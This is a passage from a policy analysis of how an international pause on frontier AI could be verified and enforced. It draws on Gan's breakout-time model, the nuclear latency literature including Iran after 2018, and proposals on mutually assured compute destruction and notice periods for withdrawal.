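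No agreement of this kind has ever operated, so any figure for how long detection would take is a forecast, not a measurement. The same is true of the AI Futures Project's estimate that a hidden project would have a 10% chance of succeeding undetected.

### How a pause can use up the time to respond

Breakout time can shrink during a pause even if everyone complies. Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower advances through its own research, at a rate a, and by learning from the leader, which closes a fixed share δ of the capability gap G each month. If the leader stops and a stays constant, the follower catches up in

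T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

The follower initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, but it learns less from the leader as the gap closes, so it takes longer than six months to make up a six-month lead. In the full model, where the follower's own research accelerates, catching up takes 12 months.

Gan assumes that both countries' compute doubles every six months, including during the pause, and that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research. The permitted models do not improve during the pause, but a government that starts cheating later has more chips, so it catches up faster. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. Monitoring that takes ten months to detect a violation would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

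Both countries must also be willing to pay for the monitoring. In Gan's example, each values mutual restraint at 2.5, a race at 1.0 and a successful secret breakout at 3.2. A country caught in time ends up in the race, so cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32% (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5). As catch-up time shrinks, maintaining that chance requires more intensive monitoring, and neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. The cost reaches this limit when catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into a planned 36-month pause.

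| Change to the example | Both countries would cooperate until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The response takes one month instead of being immediate | Month 14.8 |
| The response takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |
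| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The follower in the last row is still six months behind, but it relies entirely on its own research and catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Neither country would pay for that much unless monitoring became cheaper. At half the cost, an agreement could at least begin.

Gan's condition is weaker than the design rule. A 32% chance of timely discovery may deter a government that weighs the odds as the model assumes, but one that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding. To catch 95% of violations in time at the start of the pause, inspectors would have to discover them in an average of four months instead of 31. By Gan's formula, inspections this fast would lower each country's payoff by 6.7, more than four times its gain from cooperating.

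Gan presents the dates as illustrations, not as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from judgements in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Gan chose the cost of monitoring and, without evidence, the values that governments place on each outcome. Gan's model treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the leader's paused AI model. In one simulation, the leader loses its lead this way but restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

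The threat to restart must also be credible. A race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time in the underlying scenario, but Gan's main example assumes milder risks. With the scenario's risks, a leader that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join a race. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4.

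The same simulations show why governments might want a long pause. If both countries comply for 12 months, the risk of catastrophe falls from 80% to 27%, and after 36 months it falls to 2.3%. These figures hold only if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. If the other country keeps developing its AI regardless, a 24-month pause still leaves a risk of 79%.

In the model, catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows. If the parties stopped adding chips, catch-up time would stay constant at more than 12 months throughout the pause, because the 12-month figure assumes that the follower's compute grows while it catches up. MIRI's draft tracks new chips but allows factories to keep making them, and Plan A relies on adding chips for permitted progress. An agreement that lets the stock grow could instead require faster detection as the pause goes on, as Gan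 suggests. If the response to a violation were immediate, inspectors could take up to 11 months to detect it at the start of the pause, eight months a year in, and five months two years in.

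## Dealing with parties that stay just short of the limit or leave

A government can stay close to being able to build a nuclear weapon for decades without breaking any treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bans its non-nuclear members from building nuclear weapons and requires them to accept inspections, but it sets no minimum breakout time. It also recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, which Iran and some other governments interpret as including enrichment. Ford (2024) argues in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* that accepting this interpretation has made latency a much worse problem. An agreement on AI would have a similar problem, because any limit that lets people keep using AI leaves some parties just below it.

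### What latency buys and costs

*Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024) identifies about 250 plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, built in 33 countries since the 1940s. Only ten countries have ever made nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann argues that some of the others stopped short because latency already gave them some of the benefits of a bomb.

A latent state can threaten to build nuclear weapons if attacked, or to build and then use them. It may also be so close to a weapon that its rivals can't be sure it has none. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the book's first chapter, gives an example of the first kind of threat from 1977, when the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč warned that his country would arm itself if attacked. Yugoslavia had reactors and a small plant for separating plutonium, but no bomb.

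Such threats have three weaknesses. The punishment comes late, carrying it out also hurts the state that made the threat, and a rival may attack first to prevent it. Fuhrmann therefore expects latency to deter only when a state can already make weapons material, has a lot at stake, and can convince others that it isn't racing to build a bomb.

To test the last condition, Fuhrmann measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations between 1946 and 2010. He compared how their voting changed after one rival gained the ability to enrich uranium or separate plutonium with how it changed in similar pairs where neither did. When the newly latent state showed restraint, the rivals' positions moved 8–12% closer over at least the next six years. When it was racing for a bomb, they moved 10–32% further apart. Restrained states also had fewer international crises, and those allied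 to the United States eventually hosted more American troops. States that raced ran a significant risk of preventive attack.

Votes at the United Nations are an indirect measure of deterrence. Fuhrmann also concedes that the data record what the latent state was doing, while deterrence depends on what its rivals believed. He therefore gives the case studies more weight.

Mehta and Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, also measured latency by enrichment and plutonium plants, but reached a much bleaker conclusion. They compared latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes and found that it "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They predicted that latency would do Iran more harm than good after the 2015 deal. Fuhrmann's results suggest one way to reconcile the two studies. If restraint brings benefits and racing brings harm, an average across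 all latent states can hide the benefits.

Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, finds that a state seeking concessions from Washington bargains best at a "sweet spot" between too little and too much nuclear latency.

Ford accepts that latency sometimes deters but doubts the concept is precise enough to regulate. Almost any reasonably advanced country could build a bomb if it tried hard enough, so latency is a matter of degree, and its effects depend on who has it. Ford worries little about Germany's share in an enrichment company and a great deal about Iran, and thinks Japan's latency might even usefully restrain China. Such distinctions are hard to write into a treaty rule that applies to everyone.

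### Rearmament as a danger and as a deterrent

If the nuclear powers gave up their weapons, all of them would become latent, because they would still know how to make bombs. The economist Thomas Schelling considered that prospect in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962). A crisis could start a race to rebuild the weapons, and the winner might use its first few to stop the others from finishing. If a lead of a few weeks would be decisive, each side has a reason to start at the first sign of trouble, but neither would gain much by going first if each could finish even after the other had started.

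In *The Abolition* (1984), the journalist Jonathan Schell proposed that governments destroy their nuclear arsenals but stay ready to rebuild them. An aggressor would hold back because its victim could rearm and retaliate. Ford points out that the Acheson-Lilienthal plan relied on a similar balance when it spread nuclear plants across many countries, but doubts that the balance would be stable in a world with no weapons. Fuhrmann is more hopeful, partly because nobody can launch an unassembled weapon by accident. But Fuhrmann thinks latency offers little protection against a fast invasion unless the country is only days from a bomb, since its government could fall before finishing one.

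### Iran after 2018

After the United States left the 2015 deal, Iran gradually abandoned the deal's limits. It began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021, and its breakout time eventually fell to about a week. Former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani had once said that Iran's mastery of the nuclear fuel cycle would make attacking the country "foolhardy". For a while, other governments held back. In December 2024, Ford thought Iran's closeness to a weapon had helped persuade President Biden to oppose an Israeli strike on its nuclear sites.

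Six months later Israel bombed those sites, and the United States joined in. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026 and included more strikes on nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

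Iran's short breakout time may not have been the main cause of the strikes. Between December 2024 and June 2025 the United States had changed presidents, and Israel had already weakened Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally, Hezbollah. But Iran's progress towards a bomb was at least Israel's stated reason for attacking. Iran could make weapons material and had a great deal at stake, but it had not convinced its enemies of its restraint. Enriching uranium to 60%, which had no evident civilian purpose, made them harder to convince. Mehta and Whitlark's prediction has held up better than Rafsanjani's.

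The strikes also left other governments with less warning, because inspectors lost track of the uranium. The IAEA estimated that when the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60%, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the agency could not establish the stock's size, composition or location. Iran told the agency about the Isfahan enrichment plant in 2025 but has never let inspectors in. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reported in November that the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

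Inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the quarter before the IAEA board met that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran cited security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

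Nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time, because that requires knowing both the size of its enriched uranium stock and the number of working centrifuges. A small plant might be enough to produce the weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Starting from uranium enriched to 60%, this takes as little as 62 separative work units, which about 830 of Iran's oldest centrifuges could do in a month. The 2015 deal had let Iran run six times as many. Inspectors have not seen the 60% uranium for almost 18 months, far longer than the few weeks the IAEA estimates it would take to convert such material into bomb components.

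### Latency as insurance against losing access to AI

Some governments may want latency in AI for reasons unrelated to breaking a treaty. Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, worry that Europe is coming to depend on foreign models that it could suddenly lose. They consider full independence unaffordable, citing an estimate of $300 billion and ten years for a European digital industry that could stand on its own. They recommend "AI latency" instead, meaning the ability to build a good-enough model quickly in a crisis. A coalition of willing countries would need:

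- a permanent laboratory that adapts open-weight models and distils them, which means training smaller models on the outputs of larger ones
- strategic datasets and shared computing power on European soil
- specialists in every stage of building a model, from preparing data to safety
- government departments that use open-source AI and can switch suppliers routinely
- an agreed trigger for starting emergency production

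Ward-Jackson and McBride want a commitment modelled on NATO's Article 5, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The trigger may be the hardest part to agree on. Export restrictions or a loss of access that affected critical services might qualify, but governments that had not settled this in advance could spend the crisis arguing about it.

The main example given of nuclear latency is Japan, but nuclear and AI latency would deter in different ways. A latent nuclear state threatens to punish an attacker. Europe would weaken any threat to cut off its access to AI by being able to replace what it lost. It would not need a frontier model or have to hide anything.

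The same chips and staff could still help a government break an agreement. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could repeat a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about nine days. That might give Europe a useful emergency model, but the run would be three times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. Inspectors would have to count the reserve when estimating Europe's breakout time, whatever the reserve was for. An agreement could allow the reserve if Europe declared the chips and accepted inspections. It could also guarantee Europe's access to permitted models, which would reduce the need for a reserve.

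### Putting each side's data centres within the other's reach

A pause would leave every leading party in a position much like that of a threshold state. Each would still have its chips, researchers and best permitted models, and could resume development as soon as the agreement failed. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* presents such a failure as a bigger risk than secret cheating. It gives its author's estimate of a 20% chance that a covert project would overtake the permitted ones or be on course to do so, and the wider Plan A team's estimate of about a 50% chance that the agreement would break down.

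Because Plan A lets the stock of chips grow, a race that began later would also be faster. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A lead of a few days could then decide the race, which would make the danger Schelling described acute.

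The AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its centres against the other, and the chips would stop working without regular encrypted permission from the rival. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own hardware as it left so that the rival could not capture it. Both would then fall back on reserves in "cold storage", sized in proportion to what each owned before the deal. A co-author argues that sites further from the rival would be more likely to cause a war over the chips, or to survive because destroying them would cost too much.

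In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that vulnerable data centres could invite pre-emption, seizure or sabotage, or be destroyed in a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is more stable when enough weapons survive a first strike to retaliate. These data centres would not survive one, so each government might feel pressure to use its chips before it lost them. Friedman also notes that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests.

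The plan to destroy the hardware if a party leaves makes seizure less attractive, but a government might still gain from wrecking the arrangement. By Forethought's figures, the United States would hold 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%, while the reserves would be 80% American and 8% Chinese. Mutual destruction would increase the American advantage from less than twofold to tenfold. An American government that expected the deal to fail might want it to fail sooner, and China would have reason to fear this.

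Forethought worries more that governments would not carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, each side refrains from attacking because it fears retaliation, whereas Plan A requires the injured side to attack even though it would lose its own data centres in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy their chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy. The violator might already have copied its models elsewhere. Governments could make either mistake because they would have to decide within days or even hours, on evidence that might be ambiguous.

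Forethought leans towards stopping growth in chips while allowing slow progress in software. That would leave less hardware for a later race, but more of the permitted progress could leak to hidden projects.

### Notice before leaving

A party can also leave openly. The NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that only one more day had to pass. Fuhrmann recounts that before its first nuclear test, in 2006, North Korea showed visiting Americans a jar of plutonium and told them they had seen its deterrent. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), but the inspectors have not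 returned.

Even if a treaty had no exit clause, a government could withdraw under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties if the parties had intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implied such a right. It would have to give at least 12 months' notice. Finke adds that a government with no lawful way out may be more likely to cheat.

For an agreement that caps training compute, Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal. If a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre, the members need to be free to resume development before it catches up. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but the fastest frontier site so far took only about four. Four months is also a fairly short notice period, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements.

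This reasoning sets an upper limit on the notice period to protect members that want to leave, while the design rule sets a lower limit to protect those that stay. When a party announces its departure, the others need no time to detect it, so their warning is the notice period plus the time the departing party needs afterwards. The table tests four months against response times of three months, from the previous section's example, and one year, the minimum that one advocate of a pause wanted.

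| What the departing party still has to do | Time after the notice ends | Total warning | Enough for a 3-month response? | Enough for a 12-month response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100-equivalents | 145 days | 9 months | Yes | No |
| The same run on 3 million H100-equivalents | 5 days | 4 months | Yes | No |
| Intelligence explosion at the start of Plan A | 12 months | 16 months | Yes | Yes |
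| Intelligence explosion in 2033 | 2 weeks | 4.5 months | Yes | No |
| Intelligence explosion in 2040 | Less than a day | 4 months | Yes | No |

Four months' notice is thus enough only if governments can respond in about that time and the departing party obeys the limits until the notice expires. A party with 3 million chips that broke the limits immediately could finish the run in the second row within a week of giving notice. Inspectors would therefore have to stay in its data centres until the notice expired, and the other parties would need a way to shut down the chips if it expelled the inspectors.

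Twelve months' notice would allow a year-long response in every row, but it could keep the members bound by the limit while an outsider overtook them. An agreement could require 12 months' notice from a party that leaves alone and include a faster procedure for members to raise the limit together if an outsider approaches it. The Vienna Convention already lets the parties end a treaty at any time if all of them consent. Requiring unanimity for the joint procedure would give each member a veto, including any that was secretly helping the outsider.
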